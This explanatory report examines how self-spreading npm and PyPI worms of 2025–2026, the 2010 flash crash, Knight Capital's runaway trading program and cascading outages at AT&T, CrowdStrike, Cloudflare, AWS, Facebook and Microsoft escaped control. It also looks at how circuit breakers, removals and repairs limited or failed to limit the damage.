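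A smaller relative, Mini Shai-Hulud, followed in April 2026. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, attributes it to a group called TeamPCP and says it had compromised more than 170 npm packages by mid-May. Akamai dates a new variant to 11 May, and says that copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day. Another attack that month used one hijacked account to publish 639 malicious versions in a single hour, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

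In June a worm called Miasma reached Microsoft, which owns GitHub. GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to four Microsoft organisations. Constantin (2026), in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, reports that the attackers used credentials from an earlier compromise. One of the repositories had been at the centre of a TeamPCP attack the month before. Miasma's code ran when a programmer opened an infected repository in an AI coding tool, even if nobody installed a package.

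ChainDrop began on 4 August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026) counted 444 poisoned packages and 2,212 poisoned versions in under four hours. SecurityWeek attributes the large number of versions to the worm republishing old releases as well as the latest ones. Within two hours, the worm reached packages belonging to companies such as Deliveroo and Qlik, according to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*.

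The cases since then have been smaller. In early September somebody published four npm packages containing exactly the same worm as the 639 versions in May. Later that month, Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, described a worm in both npm and PyPI that started when a programmer ran the infected code, not when they installed it, so blocking installation scripts would not stop it. On 8 October another worm from the same family appeared in one version of a package from Tensorlake, which makes tools for AI agents.

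The most recent large attack, reported in November, was apparently not a worm. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) describes credential-stealing malware disguised as a security check. Attackers added it to every repository their hijacked accounts could change, including some that had been inactive for a decade. Researchers had seen no poisoned packages on PyPI or its Rust equivalent, crates.io, so the malware had not started spreading from package to package the way a registry worm does.

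### Two billion downloads are not two billion infections

News reports about ChainDrop often led with a huge number. The usual figure appears in the title of Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. Figures from Elastic Security Labs show that such totals measure the packages' ordinary traffic. Elastic's total covers the month before the attack.

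| Measure of ChainDrop | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monthly downloads of the affected packages | About 2 billion | Muncaster |
| Poisoned versions | 2,212 | Likhith |
| Poisoned packages | 444 | Likhith |
| Public repositories carrying the worm's label | 453, on five accounts | Unit 42 |
| Separate environments in which Unit 42 detected the worm running | 10 | Unit 42 |

At two billion downloads a month, these packages get about 11 million in four hours. Even that is much too high an estimate of infections, because the worm took time to reach most of the packages, many users would have fetched an older, clean version, and one build server may download the same package many times a day.

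The figures at the bottom of the table are too low. Unit 42 could detect the worm only where its own products were running, and it looked only at public repositories. But it calls the five accounts candidate victims, not confirmed ones, and the oldest of the 453 repositories dates from 11 May, so some may be left over from an earlier wave. The number of infected machines is somewhere between ten and several million, and nobody has published a good estimate.

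November's attack shows the same gap between exposure and harm. Poireault mentions tens of thousands of repositories that contained the malicious file. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026), which appears to describe the same campaign, reports that the file ran in at least 1,806 repositories.

### Quick removal, slow recovery

People now notice these worms quickly, and security companies often notice them before the victims do. An automated monitor alerted Elastic to ChainDrop before 6 a.m. Eastern time. Researchers flagged the Tensorlake version within minutes, and npm removed it. GitHub took down the repositories that Unit 42 had found. But removal can be slower. A day after the attack that Poireault describes, the malicious file was still in the repositories researchers checked.

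npm has tried to catch worms before anyone can install them. Corgea, a security company, says that it introduced scanning of new packages in July 2026. An automated system now holds each one for five to 15 minutes and checks it. Yet ChainDrop got through in August, and in September so did the four packages, although their payload had been public for 111 days. Cohen's theorem is no excuse here, because an exact copy of a known file is the easiest thing for a detector to recognise.

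Many projects also sign their packages with a record, called provenance, of where and how they were built. ChainDrop's first poisoned versions carried valid signatures that correctly identified their source, because the attackers had put their code into the project itself and let its normal release process publish it.

Microsoft recommends a simpler precaution, a setting in npm that blocks any package version younger than a chosen age. If programmers wait a day before installing a new version, researchers will usually have found any malicious code in it by then. But security patches also arrive a day late, and prompt patching did much to end the older worms.

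It has also become harder to cut a worm off from its operators. Defenders could block Conficker's domains in advance, but ChainDrop looked up its server's address in a small program on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and no domain registry can delete that program. On 4 August the operators used one transaction to switch every copy of the worm to a new domain, and Unit 42 saw the first connection less than an hour after the operators registered the domain. Defenders can read the same program, but they can block each new domain only after the operators have chosen it. Like Stuxnet's makers, the operators could also send new code to infected machines, so they had much more control over their worm than Morris had over his.

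Removing a package from the registry does not remove it from machines that already have it. A lockfile records the exact package versions a project uses, and Unit 42 found that lockfiles and local caches kept the poisoned versions after npm had restored a clean one. A company can also reinfect itself. In IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), the security company Sygnia describes victims who rebuilt their systems using their own published packages, which were still poisoned.

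Stolen credentials last even longer, because they work until somebody revokes them. CPO Magazine quotes a warning that thieves use them to enter other systems and often sell them. Microsoft found that one part of ChainDrop was designed to watch a stolen token and do damage if the owner revoked it, though the worm never installed that part in Unit 42's sample. The source code has been public since May, so stopping TeamPCP would not stop the worms. Unit 42 could not tell whether that group or an imitator was behind ChainDrop.

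### Counting outbreaks or counting victims

Worm outbreaks have clearly become more frequent. People released registry worms at least eight times between September 2025 and October 2026, after years in which major worms were rare. This alone doesn't show that containment has become worse, because the number of outbreaks also depends on how many people want to release a worm, and free source code makes it easier to try.

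Speed of removal is also a poor measure by itself, because its value depends on how fast the worm spreads. Many sites blocked Slammer within an hour, but this saved almost no machines. If npm deletes a malicious package after three hours, it protects everyone who would have installed it later, but the thieves keep whatever they have already stolen.

The best measure of containment is an outbreak's final size, counted in compromised machines and credentials. Internet-wide worms are much better contained by this measure than they were in 2003. The registry worms also look small beside them. Even Shai-Hulud's second wave involved only 26,300 repositories, compared with ILOVEYOU's 50 million computers. But the registry worms' victims are more valuable. Sygnia notes that a single build server may hold the keys to a company's source code, its cloud services and the systems its customers use.

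It is too early to conclude that registry worm outbreaks are getting smaller. The outbreaks of early September and October involved only five packages in total, perhaps because defenders had become quicker or because nobody who maintained many packages happened to install an infected one. Corgea warns that the four packages in September were only an entry point, and that one installation on the right maintainer's computer could have started the cycle again.

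## Who was in control during the 2010 flash crash?

Every worm was written by someone for a purpose, but the flash crash of 6 May 2010 grew out of trading among thousands of people and programs, most of them operating as usual, and it is much harder to find anyone who directed it.

The trouble began in the futures market at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A *futures contract* is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed today. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The two sides settle in cash, at $50 for each point of the index, instead of delivering shares. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Someone who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as insurance, because a gain on the contracts should roughly cover a loss on the shares.

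The exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose it holds offers to buy 100 contracts at 1,000.00 and another 100 at 999.75. Someone who sells 150 immediately gets 1,000.00 for the first 100 and 999.75 for the other 50, so the market drops by a quarter of a point. *Liquidity* is the amount people can trade quickly without moving the price much, so a book with plenty of offers near the current price is liquid.

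*High-frequency traders* are firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and try not to hold much for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, classified 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-mini on the day of the crash as high-frequency traders. Those 16 had accounted for about a third of all trading over the previous three days.

### Thirty-six minutes

Share prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described these instructions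 in a report published that September.

Waddell & Reed replied that its trades made up about 1 percent of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbed such orders easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The true share was closer to 1.5 percent of the 5.1 million contracts traded that day. But the program finished in about 20 minutes, so its share of the whole day's volume is a poor measure of the pressure it put on the market.

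High-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive, so they bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent, and there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the number that morning. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Afterwards the price steadied and rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back where it had started.

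Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* puts the fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average at 998.5 points. That is a little over 9 percent, which matches the market's total decline since the morning. The sudden drop, from about 2:41 to 2:45 p.m., was 5 to 6 percent. At the lowest point, investors had lost about $1 trillion on paper, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

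### Why selling led to more selling

The 9 percent rule rests on the reasonable idea that a busy market can absorb a bigger sale. Over the three days before the crash, an average of about 5,900 E-minis changed hands each minute. At that pace, a seller following the rule would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to sell all 75,000.

But volume counts every trade, including trades between people who don't intend to keep what they buy. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program begins by selling 900. If the buyers keep them, volume rises to 10,900 and the program sells 981 in the next minute. If fast traders instead trade each contract ten times before somebody keeps it, the 900 contracts add 9,000 to the volume. The program then sells 1,710, even though no more investors want to own E-minis than before.

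| Minute | Contracts the program sells if buyers keep them | Contracts it sells if each one changes hands ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 988 | 2,439 |
| 4 | 989 | 3,095 |
| 5 | 989 | 3,686 |
| Eventually | 989 | 9,000 |

If each contract changed hands twelve times, sales would never level off. Each contract sold would add 12 to that minute's volume, and 9 percent of that, or 1.08 contracts, would be sold in the next minute.

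Just before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of the market's volume, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. In his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that this trading sped up Waddell & Reed's sale and probably increased the sale's temporary effect on the price.

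This loop can't be the whole explanation. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when trading paused. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the seller finished at around 2:51. The program must therefore have sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was recovering. Fast selling drove the price down when hardly anyone was left to buy. A minimum price would have stopped the program at that point, but Waddell & Reed had not set one.

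### Five seconds without trading

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts a system when it crosses a set limit. The CME's rule was meant for stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's computers paused trading if the latest trade would have started a chain of these sales that moved the E-mini more than 6 points. The computers had done this several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

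Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is going wrong, but the pause kept the fast traders from passing contracts around and adding to the volume that set the selling program's pace. Kirilenko and colleagues also think a pause with an orderly reopening gets traders to supply offers together instead of racing one another. By Manheim and Homewood's standard, the pause was control rather than just oversight, because the exchange had set the limit in advance.

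Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a study also called *The Flash Crash*, doubt that the pause alone stopped the crash. They looked at a fund on Nasdaq that tracks the same index as the E-mini. Normally, offers for the fund changed within milliseconds of a price change in Chicago. This link worked until the pause, then disappeared until about 2:55.

Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in the fund were reaching the market later and later as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started labelling the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The researchers tentatively suggest that traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The pause is the more likely cause of the recovery, since the E-mini's price turned within seconds of it, but the pause and the labelling came so close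 together that their effects can't be separated using a single crash.

A committee advising the regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### Shares for a penny

The pause covered only futures. Shares of Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49, and $39.51 by 2:50. Somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple.

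Some of these prices were placeholders. Market makers, firms that stand ready to trade with anyone, had to quote both a buying and a selling price. A firm that wanted to stay out of the market could meet this requirement with a *stub quote*, such as an offer to buy at one cent, which it never expected anyone to accept. Once the real offers to buy were gone, the next order to sell at any price was matched with the stub quote. Many of the orders to sell were stop-loss orders that small investors had placed to limit their losses.

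Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled these trades, so the lasting losses fell on people who sold during the drop at low prices that were less than 60 percent below the 2:40 level. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17 did not.

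### What caused the crash?

In their final report, the CFTC and SEC staffs blamed the crash on a nervous market, a very large sale and the way Waddell & Reed carried out that sale. The staffs found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including the account on each side and which of the two had accepted the other's standing offer. The records show that accounts making long-term sales sold about 94,000 contracts during the fall. Waddell & Reed sold 35,000, little more than a third of that total.

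The same records indicate that high-frequency traders were largely not responsible for starting the crash. Together they rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, too few to cause or prevent it, and they traded in much the same way during the fall as on other days. They bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes and then sold aggressively, which made the last part of the fall steeper.

Kirilenko and colleagues think that these firms also make markets more fragile on ordinary days. When only a few contracts remain at the best price, the fast firms take them and immediately post offers at the next price. On the three days before the crash, the fast firms did 58 percent of the buying in the last 100 contracts before a price rise, compared with 34 percent overall. Slower market makers lose money to them and respond by holding fewer contracts, so they are less able to absorb a sudden sale.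 The CFTC shut off academic access to the data after the researchers' first results came out, so they could not measure this cost directly, and others probably cannot check their work.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with helping to cause the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he never intended to fill. According to the authorities, his program typically offered 600 contracts at each of four prices some way above the market, so the order book showed 2,400 extra contracts for sale. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but spoofing is a crime whether or not it causes a crash.

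Aldrich and colleagues used the full order book because trade records omit orders that never trade. They found an unusual surplus of offers to sell before the crash, at the prices where Sarao placed his orders. But similar surpluses had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash. Across 34 sample days, an extra 2,400 contracts offered at those prices was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. The market fell about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much.

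That is strong evidence against Sarao as the main cause, though an average over mostly calm days could miss an effect that appears only when buyers are scarce. Aldrich and colleagues also concede that some programs might have watched those distant offers and left the market because of them. Order books don't record why anyone withdrew, and researchers have never had access to the code of all the trading programs involved. A simulation can test whether an explanation is possible, and the one by Aldrich and colleagues produced crashes from large sales and fast trading, in line with the staff report, but they acknowledge that other models might fit too.

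In a third study, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen add that arbitrage between markets broke down, by their estimate about a minute before the pause. This left a large seller in Chicago dependent on buyers there, even if investors elsewhere would have paid more. The researchers call their evidence suggestive.

Most of these explanations are compatible. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* argues that the debate over the cause misses the point. Normal accident theory, the idea that complex, tightly linked systems can be expected to fail through combinations of small faults, supports that view. Still, the evidence that the sale and the shortage of buyers mattered is much better than the evidence for Sarao's influence.

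### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The authorities responded in 2010 with a trial that automatically stopped trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. About 30 of these shares had fallen that far on 6 May, as Gordon (2010) reports in *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*.

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the market access rule for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. These brokers must have controls designed to block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls regularly, and each broker's chief executive must certify them every year.

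Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, had been subject to this rule for about a year when it lost control of its own program. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using an order-handling feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
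3. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. It kept buying and selling because it no longer had any way of registering that an order was complete.

The server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

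Staff had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers sent them 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders, and it ended up with unwanted positions worth more than 3,000 times the limit. Its risk-monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

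In one attempt to fix the problem, technicians then made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which let incoming orders start Power Peg on those servers too. Knight could have disconnected the whole system from the market, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and orders kept going out while its staff looked for the fault.

Knight's case is simpler than the flash crash, because one firm owned the program and had the authority to stop it. But the firm lacked a working way to detect the problem, an automatic stop and a plan for responding. The SEC had already required better controls, and Knight's own reviewers had concluded that the firm complied. The reviewers had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself failed.

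### When the safeguards got in one another's way

In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement for the trial rule on single shares. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the new mechanism, limit up-limit down, which prevents trades in a share after a large, sudden move in its price. The SEC also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market from a 10 percent fall to 7 percent. The Dow's fall of about 9 percent in 2010 had not reached the old threshold.

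These rules were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower during a worldwide sell-off. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts. Many involved exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares but trade like a single share. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the SEC found that nearly half of the securities these funds held had not started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because other safeguards had delayed them.

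Suppose a fund owns one share in each of two companies, and both shares closed at $50 the night before. One opens at $47 and the other hasn't opened yet. If a trader thinks the second could be worth anything from $30 to $50, the two shares together are worth between $77 and $97, and she would be rash to bid much more than $77 for the fund. The fund's price plunges and trips its own circuit breaker, so nobody can trade the fund either. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that some ETFs did trade at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

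Delayed openings in New York don't explain everything, because the SEC also found extreme swings in a large fund made up of Nasdaq shares. But the halts clearly interacted in ways their designers had not wanted. People had raised a similar concern in 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Some thought this had sent orders to places with even fewer buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to arrive. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*, published after August 2015, accepted that the market's safeguards needed more work.

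### A result nobody chose

Many participants in the flash crash got the results they had set their programs to produce. Waddell & Reed sold all 75,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders ended up holding very little, as they always tried to. Kirilenko and colleagues remark that no one could tell from charts of those firms' holdings alone which of four days was the crash. Even the stub quotes satisfied the rule that had led market makers to post them.

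Chin and colleagues require smaller goals to serve the larger one. This requirement failed in an unusual way during the flash crash, because no trader was responsible for the larger goal. Investors in general wanted prices that reflected what companies were worth, but nobody had written a program to produce them. Such prices usually emerge from competition among buyers and sellers, and for a few minutes there were too few buyers.

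Individual off switches could not have solved this. Stopping Waddell & Reed's program at 2:40 would probably have helped. But switching off a program that was buying would have made the shortage of buyers worse, even if it was sensible for the firm, and some active traders did partly withdraw. The exchange, however, could stop everyone in the futures market at once, and its rule did so faster than any person could have decided to.

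## Why can one software fault stop so many systems at once?

Knight Capital's failure began when a technician missed one of eight servers while installing new software. In most large outages, the people or programs distributing the software delivered it to every machine, and the fault went with it. These cases involve no attacker and no program that copies itself. The companies owned the systems that failed and had full authority to change them or switch them off.

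### The same bug in 114 switches

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States broke down for nine hours. About a month earlier, the company had loaded new software into all 114 of its main switches, the computers that route calls. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, passed on an explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, had given to a trade magazine. The failure was a *cascade*, in which one part's fault causes others to fail in turn:

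1. A piece of equipment in New York developed a fault and reported it to the switch there. The switch stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment.
2. When the switch came back, it had calls waiting, so it sent messages to its neighbours in quick succession.
3. On receiving the first message, a neighbour began updating its records to show that New York was working again. If another message arrived before it had finished, the bug took effect and the neighbour shut down to reset itself.
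4. When the neighbour came back, it had calls waiting too. It sent out its own burst of messages, which shut down other switches in the same way.

Each switch recovered quickly, but its recovery brought down others. *All Circuits are Busy Now* reports that more than 50 million calls were blocked and traces the failure to one line of code. Technicians had changed the software to process certain messages faster and had tested it rigorously. But a programmer had put a "break" command inside a small block of instructions within a larger one. In the language AT&T used, this command exits the larger block, so the program skipped instructions it needed.

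Resetting is a sensible response to a passing fault in one switch, but it failed here because the neighbouring switches all had the same bug. If AT&T had kept the old version on half of its switches, those switches would have stayed up and could have carried some of the calls. Calls that still used an older signalling system got through.

Two regional telephone companies had similar trouble in June 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reports that federal regulators then planned to ask telephone companies for safeguards to stop a failure in one part of a network from spreading.

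### A file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early to catch malicious software that starts before most other programs. If an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

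At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file of new detection rules for its Falcon security software on Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of this type could test 21 pieces of information about what programs were doing, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. If a rule accepted any value for the 21st, Falcon never looked for it, so the mismatch went unnoticed.

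Every earlier rule of this type had accepted any value in the 21st position, but one of the new rules required a particular value there. When Falcon tried to read the 21st item, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mismatch. Its 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in the 21st position. The program that checked new rule files was written on the assumption that customers' computers would supply 21 items. Falcon passed Microsoft's certification tests, but those used only the rule files that existed at the time. Falcon also didn't check the length of the list before reading from it. That check would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added it six days later.

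According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million computers, under 1 percent of those running Windows. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute, more than 50 times Code Red's peak rate. CrowdStrike's customers had already agreed to accept its files automatically, whereas a worm has to find each computer and break in.

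Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others still had it on their disks and could crash again when they restarted and loaded Falcon. Some stayed up long enough to download the corrected file. For the rest, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave instructions for repairing them by hand. Somebody had to start each computer in a restricted mode and delete the file, much as somebody at Xerox had to walk up to each crashed Alto.

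CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online by the afternoon of 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release. The number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the repair was close to complete. But the percentage includes installations that never crashed, so it doesn't measure how long the typical victim waited.

### Maintenance without people

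Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, speeding it up and filtering out attacks. Its software uses a regularly updated file to tell human visitors from automated ones. On 18 November 2025 the file doubled in size. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, explained that staff had changed the permissions on a database, which then put duplicate entries in the file (quoted in Willison, 2025). Cloudflare's systems sent the enlarged file to every machine in its network, and the software that read it crashed because the file exceeded its size limit.

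The limit could have protected Cloudflare if the software had rejected the file and kept using the old one. Staff first suspected an attack, according to Prince's account in *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*. They eventually stopped distributing the file and replaced it with an earlier version themselves. *Cloudflare Incident* (2025) puts the main recovery at 14:30 UTC and full recovery at 17:06.

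A month earlier, automated maintenance had caused a longer outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a program called the Planner repeatedly drew up lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. AWS ran three copies so that the work would continue if one failed. Late in the evening of 19 October 2025, two of them interfered with each other:

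1. One Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use and started work, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner kept producing newer lists, and another Enactor quickly put one of these into effect.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the newer list with its old one. It had checked the age of its list only at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
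4. The faster Enactor then cleaned up by deleting very old lists, including the one that the slow Enactor had just installed. DynamoDB's entry was now empty.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could change, so people had to repair them. Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure. AWS then switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

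Each Enactor followed its instructions correctly, as the separated segments of a Xerox worm did when each recruited a new partner. AWS says it needs this sort of automation because DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records that require frequent changes. With that many changes, people could supervise the maintenance but couldn't have approved each one.

### Repair tools that needed the broken system

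Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began with a command meant to measure spare capacity on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command instead cut every connection on the backbone (Facebook, 2021). A tool that checks such commands should have blocked this one, but the tool had a bug.

Facebook's DNS servers direct visitors to its sites. Each server was set to stop announcing its location to the rest of the internet if it could not reach the data centres. This makes sense when one server has a bad connection, because visitors can use another. But with the backbone down, none of the servers could reach the data centres, so they all stopped announcing their locations, although they were working normally. Nobody outside could find Facebook, WhatsApp or Instagram for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services.

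Engineers normally repaired the data centres over the network that had just failed, and their separate backup connection was down too. Losing DNS also disabled many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures made it hard to get in and alter the equipment.

The owner had full authority over these machines but for a while could not use it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop ran through the system it was supposed to control. The administrators who shut down their mail in 1988 cut themselves off in a similar way. AWS engineers had a similar problem in 2025, when they had to repair internal tools before they could make much progress on DynamoDB. CrowdStrike's corrected file had to be delivered over the internet to computers that kept crashing.

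Facebook could have made its machines easier to repair remotely, but that might also have made them easier to attack. It accepted a slower recovery from a rare failure in return for better everyday security. Johnny Young, a security expert quoted by Communications of the ACM, was more alarmed that an intruder might have been able to take down the whole network with a single command.

The restart went better. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers brought the services back gradually without another large failure. Facebook had long practised for such restarts by deliberately shutting down whole regions, though it had never practised losing the entire backbone.

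### Why a repaired system can stay down

AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 a.m., but the outage lasted until 2:20 that afternoon. In 2021 the computer scientist Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this kind of problem *metastable failure*. A trigger pushes a busy system into a bad state, and a feedback effect keeps the system overloaded even after the trigger is gone.

The feedback often comes from retries. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, in the order they arrive, and apps send it 800. An app that gets no reply within two seconds gives up and resends the request, up to twice. The abandoned requests stay in the queue, so the server still processes them.

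Now the server stops for four seconds. If apps never retried, 3,200 requests would be waiting when it resumed, and its spare capacity of 200 a second would clear them in 16 seconds. But the apps have already resent the requests from the first two seconds, so 4,800 are waiting. That is 4.8 seconds of work, so new requests also wait too long, and apps send each of them three times. The server then receives 2,400 requests a second, handles 1,000, and finishes every one after the app has stopped waiting for it.

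| Seconds after the server resumes | Requests waiting, without retries | Requests waiting, with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 2,200 | 11,800 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 18,800 |
| 16 | 0 | 27,200 |

The server is working at full speed and demand hasn't risen, yet nobody gets a useful reply. Each new request arrives three times, so the queue will shrink only if new requests fall below about 333 a second. To achieve that, the operator must turn away nearly 60 percent of a load that the server handled easily a minute earlier. Restarting the server to empty the queue isn't enough, because the apps resend whatever was lost. Within about a second and a half, new requests would again be waiting for more than two seconds.

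Retries have caused real outages. Microsoft blamed one in November 2024 on a change that produced an "influx of retry requests", according to ThousandEyes.

At AWS, the feedback came from the system that manages the physical servers on which customers rent virtual computers. This manager holds a lease on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, creating what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

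AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines to empty their queues. They had restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

By then other work had piled up. New virtual computers started without network connections because the system that configured those connections was behind. Some of these delays caused working equipment to fail its health checks and be automatically removed from service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. Virtual computers that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout.

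### Microsoft's lost day

An outage in 2026 combined nearly all of these problems. On 12 November, Microsoft 365 customers in 74 countries began losing access to email and other services. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's preliminary findings. In July, Microsoft had installed an update on the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. Under heavy load, a defect in the update made parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory.

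The defect did more harm on computers with many processor cores. Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the problem was less likely to appear. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) says that three conditions coincided that day: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have coped with all three at once. The preliminary report had blamed the lost capacity, nearly 14 percent, on an unrelated fault from the day before.

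When a gateway stopped responding, Microsoft's system moved its traffic to healthy ones, which then hit the same bug. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. If total traffic stays the same, losing 14 percent of servers gives each of the rest about 16 percent more traffic. With more than 80 percent lost, each remaining server would have faced at least five times its usual load.

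Moving traffic away from a failed server is standard practice. Like the resets at AT&T and the DNS rule at Facebook, it works when the other machines are working properly. It does harm when every machine has the same fault, because each failure makes the next more likely.

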